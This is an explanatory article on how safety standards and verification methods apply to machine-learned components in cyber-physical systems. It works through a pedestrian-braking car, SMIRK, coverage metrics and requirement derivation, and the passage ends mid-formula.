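# Aligning AI components with safety, reliability and ethical standards in cyber-physical systems

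## What does it mean for a learned component to be aligned with a physical system's standards?

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, aircraft, surgical robot or power grid, uses software to sense and act on physical processes. The software reads sensors, computes what to do and drives motors, valves or brakes. The sensors then measure the physical response, which becomes the next input. For a long time, people wrote all the rules this software followed, but some parts, called learned components, now get their behaviour from training on data. A common example is a neural network that interprets camera images.

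The engineering methods that keep cyber-physical systems safe have a strong record. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But engineers developed those methods for behaviour that somebody had written down. A physical system is aligned to the extent that its learned components make it do what people intend under its safety, reliability and ethical standards.

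### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Suppose a car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h. It has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians in the camera's images. A braking rule applies the brakes fully if the network reports a pedestrian on a collision course and the car would reach that person in less than four seconds. People wrote the braking rule, but the network's behaviour was learned in training.

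The car and its numbers are invented, but its design follows SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built in a driving simulator and describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They released the system together with the evidence for its safety. SMIRK has the same four-second threshold, but its radar finds objects and supplies the time to collision, so its network only has to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. The invented car does all of this with its camera.

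At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so four seconds amounts to 56 metres. The distance it needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared (a hard stop on dry asphalt), d comes to 7 + 12 = 19 metres. The network therefore has the stretch from 56 metres down to 19 in which to notice the pedestrian. That is about 2.6 seconds, or 26 images at ten images a second, so one missed image does no harm. A long run of misses does: if the network first detects the pedestrian at 15 metres, the car is still doing about 29 km/h when it hits.

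The network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and no line in it defines a pedestrian. To train it, people collect images and draw a box around every pedestrian. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's predicted boxes are from the correct ones, and the training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce this loss. The loss rarely reaches zero, and as the National Academies committee points out, even zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about new ones. Once the developers are satisfied, they fix the parameters and install the network in the car, where it runs the same calculation on each new image. SMIRK's network is a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which divides an image into a grid and predicts, for each cell, boxes that may contain an object, each with a confidence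 score.

### Safety and reliability

Harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, a car heading for a pedestrian it has not detected is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian jumps clear. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. The National Academies committee describes deciding what is acceptable as a matter for engineers, companies, regulators and the public together, and notes that the answer varies with context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft may differ between military and commercial service.

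Reliability is a narrower idea. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines it as the probability that a component satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. This definition does not mention harm, so a component can be reliable but dangerous, or unreliable but safe.

Suppose the detector in the braking car drops out once an hour, and each time the car registers the fault, warns the driver and slows gently to a halt at the roadside. The detector is very unreliable, but nobody gets hurt. That depends partly on how the car stops. Borg and colleagues treat sudden braking for a pedestrian who is not there ("ghost braking") as a potentially fatal hazard, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

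The Mars Polar Lander was destroyed after its onboard software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Its landing legs had produced spurious signals when they deployed during descent, and the software interpreted these as touchdown, which is what its engineers had understood such signals to mean. Dulac and colleagues stress that the legs and the software both performed correctly. The designers had failed to account for how the two would interact.

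Road accidents seldom have one clear cause. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a developmental automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Fortune (2019) quoted a line from the agency's documents: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." A component that met this specification perfectly would still have been dangerous. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system also could not determine whether the victim was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's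 path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake. Police had found that the human operator was watching a television programme, and the NTSB also named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when everything works as intended but the intended function is not good enough. Much of the difficulty with learned components falls under ISO 21448, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog has run its calculation correctly but produced the wrong answer.

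### The functional safety process

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software functions working correctly. The National Academies committee describes a fixed sequence of steps that engineers use to pursue it in safety-critical systems generally.

The work starts with hazard analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong and why. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. The next step is to rank the hazards by risk. The team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake, and ghost braking as slightly less severe but almost impossible to control. Engineers then decide how to reduce each risk and write those decisions as safety requirements. SMIRK's top requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, addresses both hazards.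 One of the more detailed requirements that follow from it is that the network may miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.

Once the requirements are set, engineers design and build the system, then check it in two ways. Verification checks whether they built the system correctly, for example whether the network stays under its 7 per cent limit. Validation checks whether they built the right system, for example whether a car that meets this requirement actually protects people on the roads where it drives. After release, the operator monitors the system for anomalies and wear, and updates it. Many industries collect the results in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

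Engineers often draw this sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of single components, the bottom point is the implementation, and the right arm runs up through tests of the components, of their combination and of the complete system. Each test on the right checks a requirement or design at the same height on the left. The V-model is meant to find errors early, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the system exists.

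The effort each step needs depends on the assurance level, a grade that rises with the consequences of failure. The general scheme runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as an example of the lowest level and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of the highest. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest. The ASIL depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver can control it. Aviation has design assurance levels (DAL) A to E, with A the strictest.

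All these judgements hold only under certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small. It covers a single-lane rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The invented car needs a wider domain, such as town streets at up to 50 km/h in daylight without snow or fog. A system may still work outside its domain, but none of the evidence applies there.

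### Three links between purpose and behaviour

A learned component is aligned with a physical system's standards when the written requirements capture the system's purpose, the component learns behaviour that meets those requirements, and it behaves in use as it did in tests.

Written requirements can miss their purpose in ordinary ways. The braking car is meant to avoid hitting people without endangering anyone else. "Imminent" has to become a number, and four seconds, assuming everyone keeps moving as they are now, is a reasonable choice. But under that rule the car brakes hard for someone who would have stopped at the kerb, and does nothing about a child who stands still until the last moment and then runs. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so they exclude a person lying on the road, although any driver would want the car to stop. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call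 a discrepancy between intended and specified functionality a semantic gap. They trace such gaps to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to handing over decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody knows how to specify.

The second link is where learned components differ most from ordinary software. Some requirements are easy to state exactly. For emergency braking, Rueß and Burton define a set S of situations known to be safe and call braking, written EB, safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any situation in S leaves the car in a situation that is also in S. For the invented car at 50 km/h, S would contain the situations in which the pedestrian is more than 19 metres away. This condition concerns the real distance to a real person, but the software has only the network's estimate of whether a person is there and how far away.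 Whether that estimate is good enough depends on training. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace lines of code back to the requirement they implement. A network instead learns from training examples, which take the place of the specification and never cover every case.

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong feature during training. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. SMIRK shows that data can fall far short of a requirement even in a careful project. The network is required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the images used to develop it contained three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. Borg and colleagues kept other figures, including a child and a construction worker, for the final verification,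 so that test does check whether detection carries over to unfamiliar people, although eight figures in total is still a small sample.

The third link breaks under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training and testing. This can happen because the data left out part of the operational design domain or came from a simulator, or because situations that were rare during training become common. A detector that learned from summer afternoons may do worse on a November afternoon with low sun and dark coats, though both are daylight in a town. Its test results are still accurate for summer, but they don't show how well it works in November. All the evidence for SMIRK comes from simulation, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

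The links are worth separating because they need different repairs. If the requirements exclude people lying on the road and nobody collects images of them, adding more training images will not protect them. A network that relies on snow will still do so after the requirements are rewritten. The traditional steps match the links fairly well, with validation mainly testing the first, verification the second, and monitoring in service the third.

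Aviation has a similar scheme, the Overarching Properties, which Rueß and Burton discuss as a proposed alternative to detailed software standards. It requires a system to have the right intent, behave correctly under foreseeable conditions and cause no unacceptable harm. Intent corresponds to the first link. Correctness covers the second and third, which are better kept separate for a learned component because a network can do well on every test image and badly on the road. The condition about harm adds to the chain, since all three links can hold while the purpose itself allows too much risk.

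### Chatbots, physical harm and ethics

For chatbots, alignment usually means that a language model's answers and actions accord with people's intentions and values, and developers train for it partly by having people rate answers. A pedestrian detector takes no instructions. It outputs boxes marking where pedestrians are, and these are judged by what the car then does, measured in metres and injuries. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, draws a similar contrast. It says the need for safe operation is particularly evident in control systems and robots, while safety in applications such as chatbots is no less important but less well defined. Safety could mean avoiding invented statements in generative AI and avoiding collisions in an autonomous aircraft. The difference is one of degree. "Do not hit anyone" is clearer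 than "be helpful", but the trouble over the word "imminent" shows that people still have to work out the exact requirements for a physical system.

The National Academies report, which reflects knowledge as of the end of 2024, uses "safety" only for physical harm to people, property and the environment. It leaves privacy, fairness and ethics out of scope, while granting that they deserve serious and urgent attention. That limit is sensible for a study of engineering methods, but a car that brakes for pedestrians can raise questions of safety and fairness together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector misses 2 per cent of adults and 6 per cent of children, and that one pedestrian in ten is a child. The average miss rate is 2.4 per cent, so the car passes a requirement of 3 per cent. Every miss is a safety problem, and it is also a fairness problem that the detector misses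 children three times as often as adults. Borg and colleagues gave fairness a high priority and required training data balanced by gender and age, the only two such characteristics their simulator let them vary, but the simulator's catalogue of human figures contained no girls.

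## Which assumptions of software safety standards does machine learning break?

DO-178C sets out how to develop software for aircraft, and Part 6 of ISO 26262 does the same for cars. Both rest on the assumption that if developers work with the rigour the assurance level demands, the remaining risk from software errors will be acceptable. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) spells out this assumption for ISO 26262.

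Software safety standards call for written requirements, a design that colleagues review, code that developers can trace back to the requirements, and tests that exercise the structure of the code. Each depends on the ones before it, so a component without complete written requirements causes problems at every later step.

### Written requirements

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the three levels of requirements that developers write under DO-178C. System requirements state the overall purpose, high-level requirements add architecture and safety, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from. For the invented car, a low-level requirement that a programmer can code in one line might be to brake if the object is a pedestrian and its distance is below a threshold, which is 56 metres at 50 km/h.

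Part 6 depends on the same kind of refinement. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), an early study of the standard's 2011 edition, pointed out that the standard assumes every component has a complete specification, so that people can check each step against the one above. A top-level requirement to identify pedestrians is easy to write, but nobody can refine it into rules that cover every image. The paper suggests that such a task may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples. Some partial rules are possible. For example, requiring a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall would filter out a few false detections but leave most images undecided.

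Training images only partly make up for a missing specification. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of not having one by reviewing the methods in Part 6 and weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable, even if people can interpret the model.

### Reviews and traceability

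Part 6 also lists walk-throughs and inspections, in which people read a design or a piece of code and look for mistakes. A very small invented network shows why this is hard. It decides from an object's height h, in metres, whether the object is a pedestrian:

a = max(0, h − 1)

b = max(0, h − 2)

y = a − 2b

The first two lines are the network's neurons, small calculations that here replace any negative result with zero. The network reports a pedestrian if y is greater than 0.5. For an adult of 1.8 metres, a is 0.8 and b is 0, so y is 0.8 and the network reports a pedestrian. Solving y > 0.5 shows that it does so for every height between 1.5 and 2.5 metres.

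A programmer who wanted this behaviour would write "if h is between 1.5 and 2.5", and a reviewer would ask about children. Neither number appears in the network. The 1.5 comes from adding the 1 in the first neuron to the 0.5 in the final comparison, and the 2.5 depends on all the parameters together. A reviewer can work out the rule on paper for two neurons, but nobody can do that for a detector with millions of parameters. Salay and Czarnecki found that if a component has a specification but people cannot interpret its implementation, only about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, though nearly all the testing methods do.

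Many of the coding rules in Part 6 exist to make reviews easier. Salay and colleagues examined 34 techniques for single software units and found that about 40 per cent did not apply to learned components. For example, one rule is not to use the same variable name for several purposes, but a table of weights has no variable names. They recommended that the standard specify the intent behind such rules, which in this case is clarity.

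Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. It also links code back to requirements, since code without a requirement may do something nobody asked for. Luettig and colleagues explain that developers of a learned component can trace high-level requirements to requirements on data and performance, and then to the datasets. The trace stops there, because no one can link a particular image or requirement to particular weights. Even a link discovered by studying the network might not last. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily.

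Aviation engineers reached similar conclusions in a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee's statement of concerns (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022), compared existing aviation standards with typical machine learning development. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the committee's planned standard, later summarised the differences. In conventional engineering, people design from requirements and models, other people can audit the design, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the design comes from data, people cannot directly understand it, and its details do not trace directly to what the system needs to do.

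### Structural coverage

Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists three coverage measures for single software units. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and branch coverage requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

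The braking rule contains two conditions, and MC/DC needs three tests for it:

| Test | Is the object a pedestrian? | Is it closer than 56 metres? | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the object, and tests 1 and 3 only in the distance, so together they show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Testing the fourth combination, a distant object that is not a pedestrian, would add nothing. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the car would have braked in tests 2 and 3. If the programmer had forgotten the distance, test 3 would have failed. This method works because programmers write a branch wherever they want the software to treat cases differently, so the branches mark where behaviour changes.

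The program that runs the two-neuron network has few branches. A loop calculates each neuron, an "if" sets negative results to zero, and a final "if" compares y with 0.5. The network correctly detects an adult of 1.8 metres. The first neuron's result is positive and the second's is negative, so this test takes the first "if" both ways. A lamp post of 3 metres gives a = 2, b = 1 and y = 0, so the network correctly reports no pedestrian, and the final "if" has now gone both ways too. These two tests achieve full statement and branch coverage, and also MC/DC, because each decision contains only one condition. Yet the network misses everyone under 1.5 metres, including a child of 1.2 metres, who gives y = 0.2.

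Real detectors have the same problem on a larger scale. Their code is a short set of repeated calculations, and their behaviour depends on the parameters, which code coverage does not measure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

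### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In one experiment, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of the tested networks but covered less than 34 per cent of their neurons. Even 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only between 57.7 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. Neuron coverage therefore looked much more demanding than code coverage. But on the two-neuron network, the lamp post alone activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent while the child remains undetected.

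Researchers soon proposed finer measures. For k-multisection coverage, testers divide the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Suppose the first neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 3 in training. With three sections, the adult (0.8) and the child (0.2) share a section, so testing the adult counts for both. Ten sections would separate them, and full coverage would require a test near the child's height. Boundary coverage measures whether tests produce outputs outside the training range, and top-k coverage counts the neurons that were among the most active in their layer. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes an adaptation of MC/DC that treats neurons in one layer as conditions for neurons in the next. Surprise coverage compares the whole pattern of neuron outputs with the patterns from the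 training data.

These measures are useful for assurance only if high coverage means that few faults remain undiscovered. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 19 empirical studies published by May 2025 and found mostly discouraging results. Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and error rates on natural images. Tests with high coverage did find errors, but largely because they used images altered to fool the network. Yan and colleagues (2024) compared test sets of equal size containing different proportions of such altered images. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but the measures based on neuron outputs did not. Neuron coverage rose with the variety of object classes in a test set, at least when the set contained few classes, so it may help identify test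 sets that lack variety.

Neural Coverage, a more elaborate measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the spread of neuron outputs and the correlations between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring tests that lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42 per cent when Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images.

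Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by how many faults the tests find, because a set of images designed to fool a network will expose many errors and still leave ordinary situations untested. This is a fair criticism of some of the studies, but it does not make neuron coverage good evidence of safety. Someone who approves a system needs to know that little of importance is left to test, and no one has shown that a high neuron coverage score means this. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki still hoped that such measures could fulfil the intent of Part 6. In 2024, Luettig and colleagues judged neuron coverage ineffective and said that how much testing is sufficient remains an open question.

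### Why the problem is not randomness

A trained neural network whose parameters no longer change is usually deterministic, although people often say that neural networks are hard to certify because they are not. For the child of 1.2 metres, the output is y = 0.2 every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of learned systems as "neither random nor unpredictable". Training does involve chance, so the same data can lead to different networks. Even after training, some networks draw random numbers by design, and some parallel processors add numbers in varying orders, which causes small rounding differences.

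People probably mistake a neural network's errors for random ones because its accuracy is given as a percentage. A detector that finds 98 per cent of pedestrians in a test detects those in some images every time and misses those in others every time, so the percentage describes the mix of images in the test. Running a failed test again will normally give the same failure. Certification is hard because nobody specified the network's behaviour in full, so a correct answer for one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the next.

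### Neither a broken part nor a coding fault

Engineers cannot predict exactly when a hardware part will wear out or break, but they can estimate how often this happens and install duplicates, because two separate parts rarely break at the same moment. A duplicate of the pedestrian network would not offer this protection, because both copies would miss the same child in the same image, as would every other car with that network. Distribution shift can also raise the network's error rate without anything breaking, for example when the car moves to a street with a school. Luettig and colleagues compare such changes in operating conditions to hardware failures, since both occur randomly over time, but note that ageing is not the only cause of these changes.

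A coding fault is different because a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. Salay and Czarnecki point out that under Part 6 every failed test is serious, since developers can eliminate all software errors on known inputs, whereas a very low error rate would be acceptable for hardware. Developers of a neural network normally finish with some failed tests, and SMIRK's requirements allowed for this by setting a limit on missed pedestrians.

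A network also has no faulty line of code to correct. Suppose someone tries to repair the small network by changing the 1 in its first neuron to 0.6. The output y for the child is now 0.6, so the network detects the child, and both earlier tests still pass. But y for a road sign 2.7 metres tall rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the network classifies the sign as a pedestrian and the car may brake for it. Retraining a real detector changes millions of parameters at once, and a similar side effect could appear for any input.

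The difference matters less when engineers analyse the whole car. Salay and colleagues argue that a learned component fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, so the existing analysis of failures still applies. In a presentation, the SAE and EUROCAE committee likewise classes a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and treats the hardware it runs on as ordinary hardware that fails randomly. But the committee also links safety to performance thresholds and to accepting some errors, so "correct" means that the errors are few enough. This is a looser standard than programmers have to meet for known inputs.

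### What conventional methods still cover

The inference code, which runs the trained network, is ordinary software with exact requirements, such as multiplying certain numbers and adding the results. Developers can review it, trace it and test its structure in the usual way, and measuring coverage can reveal branches that no test has run. Salay and Czarnecki found that tests of interfaces and of resource use, such as memory and processing time, apply directly to learned components. Developers can also apply configuration control to the parameter file by giving it a version number, protecting it against changes and recording which data and training run produced it.

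Conventional hardware assurance is easiest for small networks. Luettig and colleagues say that a model running in its own partition on existing avionics hardware needs no change to the development approach, although the computer's memory and speed limit the model's size. Specialized AI chips are harder to certify because they can contain multi-core processors and other features with unpredictable timing, and because manufacturers are reluctant to disclose the chips' internal design.

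A network can behave differently in the car than it did during development. Developers usually train it on powerful machines and then convert it for a small onboard computer, which may store numbers with fewer digits. In the two-neuron network, a person 1.52 metres tall gives y = 0.52, so the network detects them. If the onboard computer rounds y to one decimal place, it gets 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so the network misses them. The camera may also sit at a different angle in the car than it did for the training images. Part 6 already requires developers to test in an environment close to the final one and to analyse any differences. Salay and Czarnecki think this may matter even more for learned components than for programmed ones. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the planned aviation standard also calls for a check that the model keeps its performance after developers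 map it onto the actual system.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) builds on this overlap. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it encourages applicants to use existing safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate. The planned standard also leaves DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, unchanged for implementing a model. This is compatible with the committee's conclusion, in its statement of concerns, that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. For the braking car, those methods can show that the onboard computer runs the network the developers approved and finishes each calculation in time, but not that the network will detect a child 1.2 metres tall.

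## How can requirements be written for behaviour learned from data?

Nobody can write down the rule for recognising a pedestrian, which is why the braking car needs a trained network and why its requirements are incomplete. Rueß and Burton observe that learning from data is particularly successful where concise specifications are difficult or impossible to write, as in translation. Writing the requirements more carefully therefore won't complete them.

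The software receives a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as three million numbers. If the pedestrian takes one step, thousands of those numbers change. Images of a person in a dark coat in the shade and a person in a white shirt in the sun may have hardly any numbers in common. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, with no greys, has about 10³⁰ possible forms, so nobody could list the ones that show a pedestrian. Engineers use several partial substitutes for the missing rule.

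### Training data

The National Academies committee treats the training examples as the specification. Rueß and Burton call these examples interpolation points because training has to fill in the outputs between them.

This assumes smoothness. If the training images show people 1.0 and 1.8 metres tall, all with boxes around them, the network should also detect someone 1.4 metres tall. But it is hard to say which images lie "between" two others, because averaging the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure, not a person of medium height. The committee adds that this kind of interpolation is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

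The examples can also be wrong, because the people who draw the boxes sometimes overlook a pedestrian or misplace a box. A missing box is harder to find than a mistake in a written requirement, because a reviewer may have to look through 100,000 images to find it.

It is also unclear how many examples would be enough. Rueß and Burton describe one method that divides the operating conditions by n yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, and collects images for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty features give more than a million combinations, and Rueß and Burton consider the method prohibitively expensive for many applications. Covering only the combinations within each pair of features would reduce the number to 760, but accidents can depend on more than two conditions. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a bright sky, the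 truck's height and its angle to the car. A dataset could contain every pair of these conditions without an image that combines all four.

### Scenario catalogues

Another approach is to list the situations the system must handle. The National Academies committee describes a scenario catalogue that divides the whole operational design domain into situations such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. An entry can also specify the weather, parked vehicles and any deliberate attacks the system must withstand. For each scenario, the designers state how much training data each learned component needs and what properties the data must have. The braking car's catalogue might include a child running out from between parked cars with the sun low ahead.

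People can read and criticise a catalogue, but not a million images. The committee suggests that several teams write requirements independently, and regards good agreement among the results as an important sign of validity. But teams with similar experience may forget the same things. If they all assume that pedestrians use crossings, they will agree and still leave out the situation in Tempe, where the Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road elsewhere.

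The catalogue is supposed to be exhaustive, which the committee acknowledges is more realistic for a warehouse robot than for a car in a town. Carmakers collect large numbers of real and simulated driving scenarios, but Rueß and Burton point out that this takes a lot of resources and that nobody knows how to tell when they have enough. Each catalogue entry also covers an endless number of images. The child between the parked cars may wear any colour, run at any speed and be half hidden by a bonnet or a van.

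### Dimensions of variation

The committee concludes that developers should specify learned components by the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" the data must exhibit. For other vehicles, these dimensions might be height, width, colour and speed. For the braking car, a requirement could be that the training data include pedestrians between 0.9 and 2.1 metres tall, with at least 500 images for every 10 centimetres of height. Anyone could check this by counting the images, and would quickly find that none showed children 1.2 metres tall.

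Data can satisfy every such requirement separately and still lack important combinations. For example, all the children might be in summer clothes. Designers can also overlook a dimension. If every pedestrian in the training data stands upright, the network may never learn features that help it recognise someone lying down. A novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unfamiliar, can fail too, because it may not register a difference that never occurred in training. The National Academies committee notes that no one can check before deployment whether the data cover all the important ways inputs can vary. Its list of research gaps begins with the need for better tools for specifying data requirements.

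### Partial specifications

Some properties of a network can be stated exactly even though the whole task cannot. One is resilience, which limits how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. In Rueß and Burton's definition, a network is locally ε-resilient at an input x if it gives the same or a similar output for every input x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures the distance between inputs.

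The two-neuron network that classifies objects by height reports a pedestrian when an object is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres tall. For an adult of 1.8 metres, it is resilient with ε = 0.3 metres, because it gives the same answer for anyone whose height is within 30 centimetres of the adult's. For a child of 1.2 metres, it is also resilient with ε = 0.3 metres, but its answer is consistently wrong.

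Other partial specifications come from the task. Rueß and Burton expect a classifier to remain correct when someone stretches, rotates or shifts a training image, and a sequence of outputs to obey the laws of physics; for example, a pedestrian cannot move ten metres in the tenth of a second between two images. Developers can build such a condition into training by adding a loss term that is zero when the network satisfies it. These rules exclude particular mistakes, but a network can satisfy many of them without being useful. One that never reported a pedestrian would be perfectly resilient to such image changes and would never report a pedestrian moving impossibly fast.

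### Accuracy targets from learning curves

A learning curve plots a component's accuracy against the amount of training data. The National Academies committee explains that designers can train the component on an initial dataset, extend the curve and estimate how much data they need to reach a chosen accuracy. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images, and each quadrupling of the dataset halves this rate. Reaching 1 per cent would then take a million images, and reaching 0.1 per cent would take 100 million, if the pattern continued that far.

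The committee describes choosing a target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system. Engineers can therefore use a learning curve to help work out what accuracy they can afford, but not to determine how much accuracy the car needs. More data will not remove every error, since no camera can see a person completely hidden behind a van.

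### From stopping distance to a requirement for the network

A safety requirement for the network has to come from what the car must do. The car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, so the network must detect the pedestrian while the car is still more than 19 metres away.

Rueß and Burton describe a general way to work backwards from the safe situations S to the perception component. Engineers first calculate which perception outputs would lead the controller to keep the system in S. This set is called the weakest precondition, written wp(controller)(S). The requirement is then

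perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S

For the braking car, this gives a limit on errors in distance. The car brakes when the reported distance falls below 56 metres. If the network always reports k times the true distance, the car starts braking at 56/k metres. It still stops in time if 56/k is at least 19, so the network can overestimate the distance by a factor of up to 2.9 without causing a collision. If the network instead reports half the true distance, the car brakes hard for someone 112 metres away, so the developers need a separate limit on underestimates to prevent unnecessary braking.

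These limits depend on the road surface. If rain halves the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 31 metres and the largest acceptable k falls to 1.8. A network that meets its requirement on dry asphalt could fail on a wet street even if its accuracy is unchanged, so the requirement has to state the braking conditions it assumes.

### Why a miss rate per image is not enough

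Suppose the developers rely on the last ten images before the car must brake. On a dry road, the car takes these between 33 and 19 metres from the pedestrian, and a single detection is enough to start braking. If the network misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the misses are fully correlated, the network either detects a pedestrian in all ten images or in none, and the chance of missing the person is 5 per cent. Both networks would have the same score in a test that counted single images.

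Misses in successive images are probably strongly correlated, because images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian against much the same background, and the network performs the same calculation on each. Even a small group of pedestrians who are hard to detect can account for most of those missed in every image. A network that never detects 1 pedestrian in 100, and misses the others independently in 4 per cent of images, still has an average miss rate of about 5 per cent.

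Suppose the car may fail to detect a pedestrian in time in no more than 1 encounter in 10,000. A miss rate of almost 40 per cent per image would meet this limit if misses were independent, but the rate would have to be 0.01 per cent if they were fully correlated. A better requirement therefore limits failures per encounter. Developers test this with sequences of images, although they need a great many separate encounters to show that a network meets the limit.

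Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such requirements for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera and a neural network to look for no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and Pai analyses its crew-alerting function. Because the pilots also look out for signs, a failed alert counts as minor and is allowed a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Following an earlier study of the system, Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to allocate part of this probability to missed signs. The resulting limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 failure in 5,000 taxi operations.

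The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the pilot takes three seconds to react. By the same formula as for the car, it needs 66 metres to stop. Detection has to begin within 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. Pai's detection window contains 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. Requiring several detections reduces false alarms, but it also means that seven misses are enough to lose the sign. If p is the chance of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, the chance of losing the sign is

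P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

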